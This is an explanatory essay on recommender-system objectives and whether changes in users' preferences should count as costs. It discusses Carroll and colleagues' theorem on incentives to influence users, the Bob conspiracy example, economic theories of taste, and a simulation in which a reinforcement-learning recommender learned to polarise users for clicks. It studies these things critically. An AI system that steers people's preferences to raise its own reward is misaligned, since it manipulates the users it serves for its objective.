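# Counting Changes in Users' Preferences as Costs in Recommender System Objectives

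## What a recommender optimises and how it can change what users want

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a person sees next from far more material than anyone could look through. It might choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video to play or the songs in an automatic playlist. Its designers build it to maximise a quantity called its objective. In most commercial systems the objective is engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies.

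People mostly click on what they want, but what they want changes over time, partly because of what they see. A company's choice of recommender therefore also affects how its users' tastes develop, whether or not anyone there considers this. Researchers disagree about whether the objective should count such changes as a cost. Some would leave them out of the objective. Others would subtract points for them, redesign the objective so that the system isn't rewarded for causing them, or ask users whether they are glad of them. Understanding this disagreement requires a rough idea of how recommenders work.

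### From candidates to a slate

A large platform has millions of items it could show and room for perhaps ten, so it usually ranks them in stages. A fast, crude filter first cuts the millions to hundreds or thousands of candidate items, such as posts from accounts the user follows, videos similar to ones she finished, and items popular where she lives. For each candidate, statistical models then predict what she would do if she saw it, such as how likely she is to click or reply and how long she would watch. The system multiplies each prediction by a number, called its metric weight, and adds the results to get the item's score. The highest-scoring items, usually after some rules about variety and prohibited content, make up the slate, which is the list she sees.

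For example, suppose a click counts 1, a like 2 and a reply 10. Post A has a 20% chance of a click, a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40. Post B has chances of 15%, 2% and 3%, so it scores 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.49 and ranks first. If the weight of a reply drops from 10 to 3, Post A ranks first instead, by 0.33 to 0.28, even though the user and the posts haven't changed.

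A recommender policy is the rule that takes a user's history of slates and choices and returns the next slate. A myopic recommender maximises only the response to its next recommendation. A long-horizon recommender maximises the sum of responses over many future recommendations, usually by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe recommenders as traditionally myopic and the long-horizon kind as a growing trend. One good reason for the trend is to avoid clickbait, which gets a click today but lowers the user's trust in the platform afterwards. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

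### Tastes as vectors

The technical papers mostly replace the long list of predicted behaviours with a simpler model. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector u_t, a list of numbers with one for each feature that content can have. They represent an item as a vector x over the same features. The item's value to the user at that time is the dot product u_t · x, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

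For example, items could have two features, dry journalism and sensationalised news, a pair that appears in the conference slides for *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A user with u_t = (1.0, 0.4) gets 1.0 from a purely dry report, x = (1, 0), and 0.4 from a purely sensational one, x = (0, 1). A piece that is half of each gives her 0.7.

This notation treats engagement and value to the user as the same quantity. That is a large assumption, since people sometimes spend an hour on videos they don't enjoy. The notation is still a useful starting point, because the problem of shifting preferences arises even if the assumption is true.

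People don't always take the item they value most, so the model also needs a rule that turns values into choices. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model, an old standard in economics:

chance of choosing x ∝ (share of the slate that is x) × e^(β × u_t · x)

The parameter β measures how reliably the user follows her own preferences. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best item nearly every time. Suppose the user above chooses between one dry report and one sensational one. At β = 1, the dry report gets a weight of e^1.0 ≈ 2.72 and the sensational one e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, so she picks the dry report about 65% of the time. At β = 4 she picks it about 92% of the time. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but β still affects the score, because the average value of her choice rises from about 0.79 at β = 1 to 0.95 at β = 4.

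### Four changes that look alike in the data

Suppose a woman opened two chess videos in January and forty in March. At least four quite different things could explain the increase.

The system may have learned that she already liked chess. In that case, the platform could not have inferred this in January, but its estimate was accurate by March. The slates changed because the estimate improved, while u_t stayed the same.

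She may instead have learned something about the items. She had assumed that chess videos were lectures on opening theory, then watched one that was funny. She has always liked funny videos, and now she knows that some chess videos are funny.

She may instead have formed a habit. When she opens the app on the bus, she taps the chess thumbnail because she did so yesterday. Repetition has strengthened the behaviour, but she may not enjoy chess any more than she did in January.

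Finally, her taste may have changed. If she were shown the same video in both months and knew exactly what it was each time, she would value it more in March. This change in u_t itself is a preference shift, and the dispute is over how harmful or valuable such shifts are. The recommender may not have caused it, since a friend could have taught her to play over Christmas. An *induced* preference shift is one that would not have happened under some stated baseline, and much of the argument is about which baseline to state.

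These kinds of change are less distinct than the chess story makes them look. Economists have argued for decades over whether temporary factors such as hunger or mood count as changes in taste. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues say that a change of belief, or not wanting breakfast straight after breakfast, should generally not count as a change in what someone wants. But they concede that techniques for inferring preferences from behaviour don't separate these things, so they define their framework over "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. One kind of change can also cause another, as when a change of belief leads to a change of taste. In the 2022 paper's simulation, what a user sees shapes what she expects to see next, and she then drifts towards preferences that will be convenient given those expectations. Someone who comes to believe that only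 sensational news is on offer, for example, has a reason of sorts to start liking it.

In the choice model, clicks alone can give a misleading picture of a user's preferences in several ways. For example, if the earlier user with u_t = (1.0, 0.4) and β = 1 is shown three sensational stories for every dry report instead of a balanced slate, her rate of choosing dry journalism falls from 65% to 38%. An analyst who looked only at clicks would conclude that she was losing interest in serious news, even though only the slate had changed.

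Correcting for the slate helps, but it isn't enough to identify a user's preferences. In the logit model, the relative chances of choosing two items depend only on the difference between their values, multiplied by β. A user with preferences (3.0, 2.4) would therefore choose between these two reports just as the first user does, despite valuing both much more. So would a user with (2.0, 0.8) and β = 0.5, who cares twice as much about the difference between the reports but chooses twice as erratically. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that more than one belief about a user's preferences can fit exactly the same choices. They found that this did little harm in their own experiments, where they restricted the form that preferences could take. They also argue that assuming some choice model is close to unavoidable when inferring preferences from behaviour. Poor predictions of choices may reveal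 that a model is wrong, but nobody can check the inferred preferences directly against real ones. They therefore tested their method on simulated users, whose preferences they had written themselves.

Better evidence would come from showing people the same slate at both dates, telling them what each item is, or asking them what they think of it. Ordinary click logs contain little of this evidence.

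### What an engagement score leaves out

A long-horizon recommender that optimises for engagement maximises the sum of u_t · x_t over time, where u_t is the user's preferences at time t and x_t is what she chose then. The sum scores each choice by the preferences she has when she makes it. It has no term that compares u_t with the preferences she started with, or with the ones she would have had otherwise.

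So start with the reader at (1.0, 0.4), who gets 1.0 from each dry report. Suppose that months of carefully chosen slates move her to (0.2, 1.5), and the system now serves her sensational stories at 1.5 each. By the engagement score this is a 50% improvement. Under her original preferences the same stories are worth 0.4 each, and that number appears nowhere in the calculation. In their 2022 paper Carroll and colleagues take this to its limit: a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still count as performing well, so long as she stayed engaged. (The penalised objective that they propose works by putting versions of the missing number back in.)

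If the system had instead led her to like something she would later be grateful for, the score would not count that benefit either, except through any extra clicks.

The score ignores shifts in preferences, which matters because some preferences can produce higher scores than others. If the shifts were random, ignoring them would be fairly harmless. A platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and people with strong preferences for a type of content may engage more than people who are lukewarm about everything. Predictable preferences also raise the score, as the increase from 0.79 to 0.95 showed. Even if nobody at the company intends it, a method that searches for policies with high long-run totals will tend to settle on policies that move users towards higher-scoring tastes, if such policies exist and the search is good enough to find them.

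The incentive depends on those conditions, though. The simulation in the 2022 paper has one region of possible tastes where β reaches 4 and another where it reaches only 1. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the experiment so that a reinforcement-learning recommender would act on the incentive, and that not every real setting will have that property. A myopic recommender can also change users' preferences, just by serving them more of what they last clicked on. Whether any of this happens on actual platforms, and how much, is a separate empirical question.

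### Where the question came from

At a public seminar in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to get more reward, and that for a social media feed, the relevant part of the world is the user's brain. The system, he said, "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", and can then send you what it predicts you will click on. *Unknowable Manipulators*, a 2017 paper by Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, had already raised the possibility of manipulative feed algorithms.

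*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) quotes Russell's remark and represents it as a diagram. One arrow runs from the content the system selects to the user's opinions, and another runs from those opinions to the user's clicks, which are the system's goal. The paper proves that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of cause and effect runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to its goal. The user's opinions are on such a chain. For instance, a more emotional user might be easier to predict and so yield more clicks. The diagram shows that the incentive is possible, but it doesn't include the sizes of the effects, which determine how strong the incentive is.

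Krueger and colleagues wrote in 2020 about hidden incentives for a learning system to change the population it serves, and Evans and a co-author wrote in 2021 about what they called user tampering. The paper by Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, appeared in 2022, as did one by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt on objectives that keep chosen causal paths out of an agent's calculation. This work mostly assumed that certain shifts were bad, or at least suspicious, and looked for ways to detect or prevent them. By 2024 Carroll, Russell and others were asking the more basic question of which preferences a system should try to satisfy when a person's preferences change.

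### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can at each step either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. Bob's ratings of the two actions depend on which state he is in.

| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
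|---|---|---|
| Bob before the content changes him | −100 | +10 |
| Bob after the content has changed him | +100 | −100 |

The values for doing nothing come from a second example in the same paper, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

A myopic recommender that starts with Bob in his natural state compares −100 for exposing him with +10 for leaving him alone, so it leaves him alone. If the recommender instead maximises the total over three steps, scoring each step by the ratings Bob has at that step, leaving him alone gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 and exposing him every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone is still better, at 20 against 0, but from three steps on the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. Bob hates the first exposure, but his high ratings for the later ones are sincere.

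No policy is best by both sets of Bob's ratings, a condition the paper calls normative ambiguity. One could argue for using the first Bob's ratings because he says in advance that he would not want the content even if he became a conspiracy theorist. But the same argument supports using the second Bob's ratings, because he wants the system to keep showing him conspiracies even if he stops believing in them. The table gives no reason to treat either one as the real Bob.

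A parallel example makes this harder. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates the nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she rates it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then. All the ratings are the same as Bob's, but many people who want the system to leave Bob alone will want it to nudge Diana.

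## The case for giving preference shifts no cost of their own

Bob's ratings and Diana's are identical, so a rule that uses only the ratings can't protect Bob from conspiracy theories without also leaving Diana on the couch. One response is to stop looking for such a rule and use real-time scoring, which evaluates each choice by the preferences a person has when she makes it. A change in her preferences would neither add to the score nor subtract from it. Engagement-driven systems already work roughly this way, mostly by default, but there are also serious arguments for the position.

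People's tastes change constantly in response to what they come across. A teenager hears a friend's jazz records and ends up loving jazz, and nobody thinks the friend has done harm that should be weighed against the teenager's enjoyment. Libraries and schools also change what people want, and much of their value lies in doing so. A recommender has no untouched set of preferences to preserve, because the tastes a user brings on her first day came from her parents, her school and whatever platform she used before.

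A penalty also needs a baseline to measure from. If the company uses a user's tastes in January, those tastes will influence what the user is shown in March, even though the user may no longer share them. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. In much of ordinary life, the later instruction takes precedence. A new will, for example, replaces an old one even if its terms would have appalled the person when they wrote the old one.

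A penalty that treats all preference changes alike discourages users from leaving a conspiracy community as much as from joining one. If the penalty treats changes differently, the company's employees decide which political, religious or sexual tastes their customers should be slower to acquire, through a number that those customers never see. People who would accept such paternalism from a doctor may not want it from a video app.

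These arguments establish that a change in taste isn't bad in itself, but they are weaker as a defence of engagement scoring. Unlike a recommender optimized for engagement, the friend with the jazz records isn't running millions of trials to find out which record will make the teenager easiest to please. And a company that doesn't penalize shifts may still be steering its users' tastes for its own benefit if its objective scores some tastes higher than others. That is hardly better than steering them for the users' benefit.

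### Stable tastes and accumulated capital

Some economists have gone further and argued that most apparent changes in taste aren't real. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. Economists would then have to explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and past experience, and could no longer attribute failed predictions to changes in taste.

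Music is one of their main examples. On their account, a listener wants musical enjoyment rather than recordings as such. She produces it from the time she spends listening and from an ability to appreciate music, a kind of consumption capital that she has built up through past listening. After a hundred hours of jazz, the next hour gives her more enjoyment than the first one did, so she listens more. In the theory, she still wants musical enjoyment and has become better at getting it from jazz, although she seems to have acquired a new taste.

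To put this in the notation of preference vectors, let K_t be the capital she has at time t, and let W(x, K) be a fixed function that gives her enjoyment of item x at capital K. Then

u_t · x = W(x, K_t)

and the vector u_t only describes W at one level of capital. If W really is fixed, her enjoyment in January and her enjoyment in March are readings on the same scale, and adding them together makes sense. A long-horizon recommender that maximises the sum is maximising her enjoyment over the whole period. Charging it for changes in K would be like charging a gym for its members' muscles. This is probably the best justification there is for adding up scores that a person gives at different times with different tastes.

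An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition, relabelling each one as a change in capital. The objection seems a little harsh when the theory is used to explain behaviour, since relabelling can be useful if it makes people look for causes. It is stronger when the theory is used to judge whether someone is better off.

The reason is that adding to W any amount f(K) that depends on capital and not on the item leaves a user's choices unchanged in the logit model. At any one moment K is the same for everything on the slate, so f(K) raises or lowers all the items equally. The reader whose tastes moved from (1.0, 0.4) to (0.2, 1.5) used to get 1.0 from a dry report. If f is zero, she now gets 1.5 from a sensational story and 0.2 from a dry report. If her new state also makes her anxious, so that f is −2, she gets −0.5 from the sensational story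 and −1.8 from the dry report. The gap is 1.3 in both cases, so her clicks between the two are the same whether the shift left her better off or much worse off.

She could reveal f(K) by choosing between levels of capital, for example by knowingly deciding to become a reader of sensational news. The consumers in the theory choose this way, taking into account that what they listen to today changes how much they will enjoy listening tomorrow. This describes someone who sets out to learn to like opera, but not someone whose feed has been drifting towards opera, or towards outrage, without her noticing. The theory therefore supports real-time scoring most strongly when users foresee the change and choose it, and gives much less support when the system steers them.

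### Advertisements as part of the product

Advertising is the closest older parallel to the recommender problem, because advertisers set out to change what people buy and many critics have accused them of changing what people want. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) fits advertising into the stable-tastes framework by treating advertisements and the goods advertised as complements in "stable metautility functions". The consumer's satisfaction depends on the advertisements she sees as well as the goods she owns, but the function that describes it does not change. Murphy also compares advertisements to complementary goods in Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*.

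Two things are complements, in this sense, if having more of one increases the benefit of getting more of the other, as with printers and ink. For a good and its advertising, the condition is ∂²U/∂x∂A > 0, where U is utility, x is the amount of the good and A is the amount of advertising. The Marketing Society describes a finding that people paid more attention to advertisements for a car after they had bought it, which Becker and Murphy say this idea can explain. The finding would be surprising if advertisements only persuaded people to buy, but owners might pay attention because the advertisements add to their enjoyment of the car. They might also be looking for reassurance that they chose well.

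By analogy, a playlist that makes a listener keener on a song would be part of what she enjoys, so there would be no harm to count. But an advertisement is a complement to a good if it raises the *extra* benefit a person gets from having that good, and it can do this while making her worse off overall. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that advertisements that make people discontented with their possessions are also complements and sell goods just as well.

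For example, suppose a woman values her old shoes at 4 and a new pair at 5, and the new pair costs 3. She keeps the old ones. One advertisement glamorises the new shoes, raising their value to her to 8. Another instead makes her ashamed of the old shoes, lowering their value to her to 1. In both cases the new pair is now worth 4 more to her than the old pair, so she buys it, and the sales figures would be identical. After paying, she has 8 − 3 = 5 in the first case and 5 − 3 = 2 in the second, compared with the 4 she started with.

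Becker and Murphy allow for this. In their model, advertisements can be goods or bads, and several variables determine whether there is too much advertising. Quiggin draws from the model the test that people will pay for an advertisement that is a good but must be paid or forced to sit through one that is a bad. He argues that most advertising is a bad by that test.

The test is harder to apply to a feed. Choosing to open one doesn't clearly show that people want its steering, because the steering comes bundled with their friends' photographs and the videos they came for. A company would learn more by offering the same material with and without the long-horizon steering, explaining the difference, and seeing which version people chose.

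### Welfare when the yardstick moves

Other economists accepted that tastes change and asked how one could still judge whether people were better off. In *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (1971) studied consumers whose preferences depend on what they consumed in the previous period, and asked when a single stable ordering could still rank their long-run choices.

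A user's approval of each change may not show that the changes together are good for her. Suppose a woman spends 4 hours a week on music and 12 on documentaries, and she always values an hour of whichever she has recently had less of five times as much as an hour of the other. She has had less music, so her present week is worth 5 × 4 + 12 = 32 to her. A service offers 6 hours of music and 4 of documentaries, worth 5 × 6 + 4 = 34, and she accepts. She has now had less of documentaries, so her new week is worth 6 + 5 × 4 = 26. The service then offers 2 hours of music and 6 of documentaries, worth 2 + 5 × 6 = 32, and she accepts again. She approved both changes by the tastes she had at the time, but she ends up with half as much of each as she started with.

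The woman would avoid the trap if she could foresee it, as Stigler and Becker's consumers would. But a recommender that checks only whether she prefers the next change to her present situation would lead her into it. Her approval of each step isn't enough to show that the whole path was an improvement.

In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman took a different route. They judged advertising by the consumer's tastes before it and also by her tastes after it, to see whether the verdicts agreed. Their central argument can be put in one line. Hold tastes fixed at either standard and let a monopolist advertise slightly more. Using the tastes that prevail after the advertising, the change in total welfare is approximately

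ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − x Δp

where Π is the firm's profit, x the quantity it sells and p the price. A firm that has already chosen its most profitable level of advertising gains almost nothing from a little more, so ΔΠ is about zero. What remains is −x Δp, a loss whenever advertising raises the price. If the last part of a campaign raises the price of 1,000 pairs of shoes by £2, buyers lose about £2,000, and the firm has spent its extra takings on the campaign. By the tastes people had before the campaign the result is worse still, since they have also bought shoes that they would not have thought worth the price.

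This method is attractive because nobody has to decide which tastes are the real ones, so long as both give the same answer. But it depends on the advertising raising the price and on holding tastes fixed during each comparison. Holding tastes fixed leaves out any pleasure that the change of taste brings, an objection Franklin Fisher and John McGowan made in a 1979 comment, reprinted with the original in Edward Elgar's *The Economics of Advertising*. If the glamorous advertisement really raises the shoes' worth to their owner from 5 to 8, a comparison that uses one set of tastes will miss that gain.

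The two traditions disagree about whether that gain is real. Becker and Murphy can count it because they place both numbers on one unchanging scale. Dixit and Norman don't compare the scales of two different states of mind. Their formula doesn't apply directly to a free app, which has no price to rise, but their reason for caution still applies. A user's higher score after a shift is evidence of a benefit only if the score means the same thing before and after.

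### Tastes that accurate recommendation prevents

Users can also lose out when their preferences don't shift. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, models this in *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, and summarises the model in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*. He starts from consumption capital but changes one assumption. In the standard model, enjoyment always rises with familiarity, but in Knight's it follows an inverted U, rising at first and then falling as the listener gets sick of the style.

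His example is hip-hop, which began at Bronx parties in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. He imagines an algorithm that controls all music discovery in 1978. It recommends some early hip-hop to people accustomed to disco and funk, who don't much like it, so it stops. The algorithm predicted their response accurately, but by stopping, it kept them from hearing the music often enough to learn to like it.

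Suppose, for example, that a listener gets 0.6 from every disco track, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1 from her first five hip-hop tracks. In a trial of two tracks of each genre, disco has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.6, but in a trial of five, hip-hop is ahead by 3.4 to 3.0 and its lead is still growing.

Knight describes two ways a recommender can go wrong here. The first is to model the effect of familiarity perfectly but plan over too short a period. He argues that platforms usually run their tests for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. The second is to treat strong engagement that comes from familiarity as a sign that the music is good, play the music until listeners tire of it, and then correctly predict that they will tire of it. Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the predictions fit the data because the recommender's own choices produced the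 data.

*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researcher ran 1,000 simulated trials to check the mathematics. In the model, the flawed recommender eventually stops exploring. It can also get stuck alternating between a good item that it has overplayed and a mediocre one, without ever detecting that a rest would restore people's enjoyment of the good one. Moderate prediction errors help because they give overplayed items a rest and unfamiliar ones a chance. If the errors are too large, listeners are worse off again because the recommendations no longer reflect what anyone likes.

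Knight's model included no real listeners, and the benefit from noise depends on the recommender being short-sighted or mistaken. A recommender that modelled familiarity correctly and planned over decades could explore on purpose, and Knight recommends longer evaluation periods and deliberate exploration. It is unclear whether real platforms are as stuck as the ones in his model. His evidence that they are is mostly suggestive, such as complaints that Spotify has become more conservative.

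Still, the model poses a problem for penalising preference shifts, because the listener's gain is itself a preference shift. An objective that subtracted points when she left her disco-era tastes would make hip-hop even harder to discover. But the model doesn't support a plain engagement score either, if the company calculates it over a few weeks. The remedy is to let the recommender accept low scores now for higher ones later, which is also the ability it would need to convert Bob.

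### When changing the user pays

Real-time scoring makes Bob worth converting from the third step on. Compared with leaving him alone, exposing him costs the system 110 points on the first step and gains it 90 on each later one, so over H steps the totals are

converting Bob: 100H − 200  leaving him alone: 10H

and at H = 30 they come to 2,800 and 300. The listener learning to enjoy hip-hop presents the same pattern on a smaller scale, with an early loss and a later gain. An objective that adds up real-time scores has no way to treat the two cases differently.

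Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, their Theorem 1. It covers a simplified world with finitely many situations and only two possible states of the user's preferences, here labelled A and B. The user starts in A. The system can move her to B only by taking a particular influencing action in a situation that it is able to reach, its actions have certain effects rather than probable ones, and once she is in B she can't go back. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time score per step that policy π earns over an unlimited future, starting from situation s with the user's preferences in state θ. Let s₀ be the initial situation, s′ the situation just after the influencing action, and Π_A the set of policies that never move her out of A. If some policy π satisfies

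r̄(π, s′, B) − max over π_A in Π_A of r̄(π_A, s₀, A) > ε

for some ε > 0, then there is an incentive to influence her preferences whenever the horizon is long enough. By an incentive they mean that *every* policy which is best under the objective changes the course of her preferences, compared with a policy of doing nothing.

In words, if the system can get more reward per step from the changed user than it could ever get from the unchanged one, then given enough time its best policy is to change her. It gives up reward once to change her, and the extra reward continues afterward. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bob doesn't meet them, because he returns to his natural state when the system leaves him alone, yet converting him still increases the system's total reward.

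However, "enough time" could be very long. If the one-off cost is 110 points and the system then gains an extra 0.1 points a step, it needs more than 1,100 steps to come out ahead. The theorem also gives distant scores the same weight as immediate ones, whereas many learning systems discount distant scores. If a recommender gives each step half the weight of the one before, the later gains from converting Bob add up to only 90, even over an infinite future, so it does not convert him.

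The result also depends on the two states' ratings sharing a scale, the assumption that divided the economists. If we rescale Bob's ratings in each state so that his worst option scores 0 and his best scores 1, leaving him alone earns H points over H steps, and converting him earns H − 1, because the first exposure scores 0. The system then has no incentive to convert him. One could defend either scale, but raw clicks and minutes aren't rescaled this way. A company that adds them up in effect gives a user more weight now that she watches for four hours a day than when she watched for one.

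Shortening the horizon until conversion no longer pays would remove this particular incentive, though it can bring others, clickbait among them.

### A simulated recommender that learned to polarise

The theorem describes the best possible policy, but a learning algorithm might never find it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether one would. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click. It never observes the user's opinions, only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of those she has clicked.

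Each user has a probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others, and the strong right user starts at 40% for right-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. The other three users are a moderate left user, a moderate right user and a centrist. The researchers then added a rule based on research that found exposure to opposing views can harden people's own. Whenever the recommender shows a partisan user a post from the opposing side, the rule multiplies her probability of clicking on her own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a cap of 75%.

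They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. They chose ordinary Q-learning over the deep version that companies favour because the ordinary version provably converges on the best policy. They then observed the trained recommender over 10,000 runs with each user.

With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of each run testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed the centrist what she already liked, since the added rule gave it no way to polarise her. The same three phases appeared with four new users who had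 not appeared in training.

By a rough calculation, showing the strong left user some right-wing posts can increase her total clicks. If the recommender had an accurate estimate of her tastes from the start and showed her only left-wing posts, the expected total would be 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose instead that it shows her eight left-wing posts, then seven right-wing ones that raise her chance of clicking a left-wing post to the 75% cap, then fifteen more left-wing ones. The expected total is then 3.2 + 0.7 + 11.25, or about 15 clicks. An average boost of around 9% per right-wing post would be enough to reach the cap.

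Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude policy that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then uses only the source that has done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept converging on the polarising policy when a less manipulative one would have done nearly as well. The comparison is slightly unclear, though, because about a third of the random posts come from the side opposed to a partisan user and polarise her by accident.

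The experiment shows that when a polarisation effect exists and increases a standard algorithm's reward, the algorithm can find it without being programmed to look for it, and can tailor it to users on both sides. It can't show that political feeds polarise people, because the researchers wrote the effect into the simulation. They accept that their environment was highly abstracted and that it reveals less about how the behaviour would appear in a real system.

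### From a possible incentive to actual harm

A defender of zero cost can accept the theorem and the simulation and still say that neither is evidence of harm. Kasirzadeh and Evans themselves distinguish between tampering that an algorithm *could* learn and tampering that it does exploit. An algorithm could learn to tamper if changing the user's preferences would raise its reward. It exploits tampering only if, once trained, it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made if recommendations had no effect on preferences. On a real platform, the first condition may hold without the second because the effect is too weak, the horizon too short or the training data too noisy.

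The word "influence" in Theorem 1 is also neutral. A system that teaches someone to love hip-hop, or gets Diana off the couch, influences its user as surely as one that converts Bob. To show that the incentive is harmful, a critic has to show that the tastes that earn the system more are also worse for the people who have them. Sometimes those tastes will be better for them, since people who find something they love tend to use it a lot.

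This reply refutes the claim that long-horizon recommenders must be harming their users. But it doesn't justify setting the cost at zero, which would take evidence that shifts are mostly harmless or that scores from before and after a shift are comparable. Engagement data can't confirm either. The woman ashamed of her old shoes leaves the same sales record as the woman delighted with her new ones. If a platform were changing its users for the worse, the first sign in its own figures might well be a rise in engagement.

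## The case for penalising shifts away from a baseline

Engagement can rise just because users' tastes have moved to suit the system, so a company that wanted to notice such a change would need a second measure. Carroll and colleagues propose one in their 2022 paper. They score a user's choices by the preferences she has now, score the same choices again by the preferences she would have had under a baseline, and treat a large gap as a warning. A company could use the gap to compare recommenders before releasing one. It could also subtract the gap from the objective during training, to penalise a recommender as its users' preferences move away from the baseline.

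The argument for penalising these shifts is mostly caution. Nobody has a reliable definition of a harmful change in taste, but a long-horizon recommender searches for changes that raise its own score, so there is less reason to trust those changes than the ones people go through anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore name a few "safe shifts", which are ways for preferences to change over time that they somewhat trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect until someone has investigated. Researchers who study side effects reason similarly about a robot whose instructions don't mention the vase in its path. They can't list everything the robot shouldn't break, so they penalise it for leaving the world very different from how it would otherwise have been.

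### Predicting what a new recommender would do

The company wants to know the gap before releasing the recommender, when nobody has observed the preferences that the gap depends on. Earlier researchers studied stored data, experimented on real users, or simulated users with handwritten rules. Carroll and colleagues also simulate users, but learn the rules from records of past slates and choices.

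A preference model takes a user's history and outputs probabilities for what her preferences will be at the next step. An assumed choice model combines these with the next slate to give the probability that she picks each item. Training adjusts the preference model until the choices users made get high probabilities. Because the records contain no preferences, the model learns to predict ones that would explain the choices.

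To try out a new policy, the company has the policy produce a slate, samples a choice from the model, adds both to the user's history and repeats. Averaging many runs shows how a population's tastes would probably change. The model has to work on histories unlike any in its training data, and Carroll and colleagues hope it will if the data come from many different policies.

To apply a penalty, the company has to make a harder kind of prediction. It must estimate what the same user's preferences would be if she had used a different recommender from her first day, and no data set records one user under both recommenders. Carroll and colleagues train a second model to infer her initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would develop under the baseline. The third model, which starts from an estimate and has no other information about her initial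 state of mind, was generally the least accurate in their tests.

### Measuring the gap

Let x_t be the item a user chooses at time t, u_t her preferences at that time, and u_t^safe her preferences at that time under the baseline. The distance between the two courses of preference is

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe]

where E means the average over the chance element in her choices.

Suppose a reader starts with preferences (0.8, 0.6) for dry and sensational news. Months later her preferences are (0, 1), and she picks a purely sensational story, x = (0, 1). The story has a value of 1 under her current preferences and 0.6 under her original ones, so that step adds 0.4 to the distance.

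This example uses her starting preferences as the baseline, which Carroll and colleagues call a very crude choice. They add a second baseline, natural preference shift, because people's tastes also change without any recommender. Ideally, this baseline would be how her preferences would change if she could see all existing content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they approximate it with the preferences she would form under random recommendations, which at least aren't chosen to steer her. If random recommendations would have taken her to (0.6, 0.8), the sensational story is worth 0.8 by that baseline and the distance is 0.2.

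D depends on what she picks as well as on how far her tastes have moved, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense. If she picks a story halfway between her old and new tastes, roughly (0.45, 0.89), both versions of her value it at 0.89. D is then zero, even though her tastes have changed a great deal. If she picks a purely dry story, it is worth 0 to her now and was worth 0.8 before, so D is −0.8 and the penalty becomes a bonus. D penalises the recommender when she picks things she values more now than her baseline self would have. That often happens when her tastes shift, but her tastes can also shift without it.

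### A vote among versions of the user

Let E be her total engagement, and let V₁ and V₂ be the value of the same choices by her starting preferences and by her preferences under random recommendations. The two distances are D₁ = E − V₁ and D₂ = E − V₂. Subtracting them from engagement with weights λ₁ and λ₂ gives

E − λ₁D₁ − λ₂D₂ = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)E + λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂

The penalty is therefore a weighted vote among three versions of the user: the one she is now, the one she was at the start, and the one she would have become under random recommendations. In their experiments Carroll and colleagues give the three values equal weight, which means λ₁ = λ₂ = 1/3. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds the distance to the reward instead of subtracting it. This must be a slip, since it would reward the shifts.)

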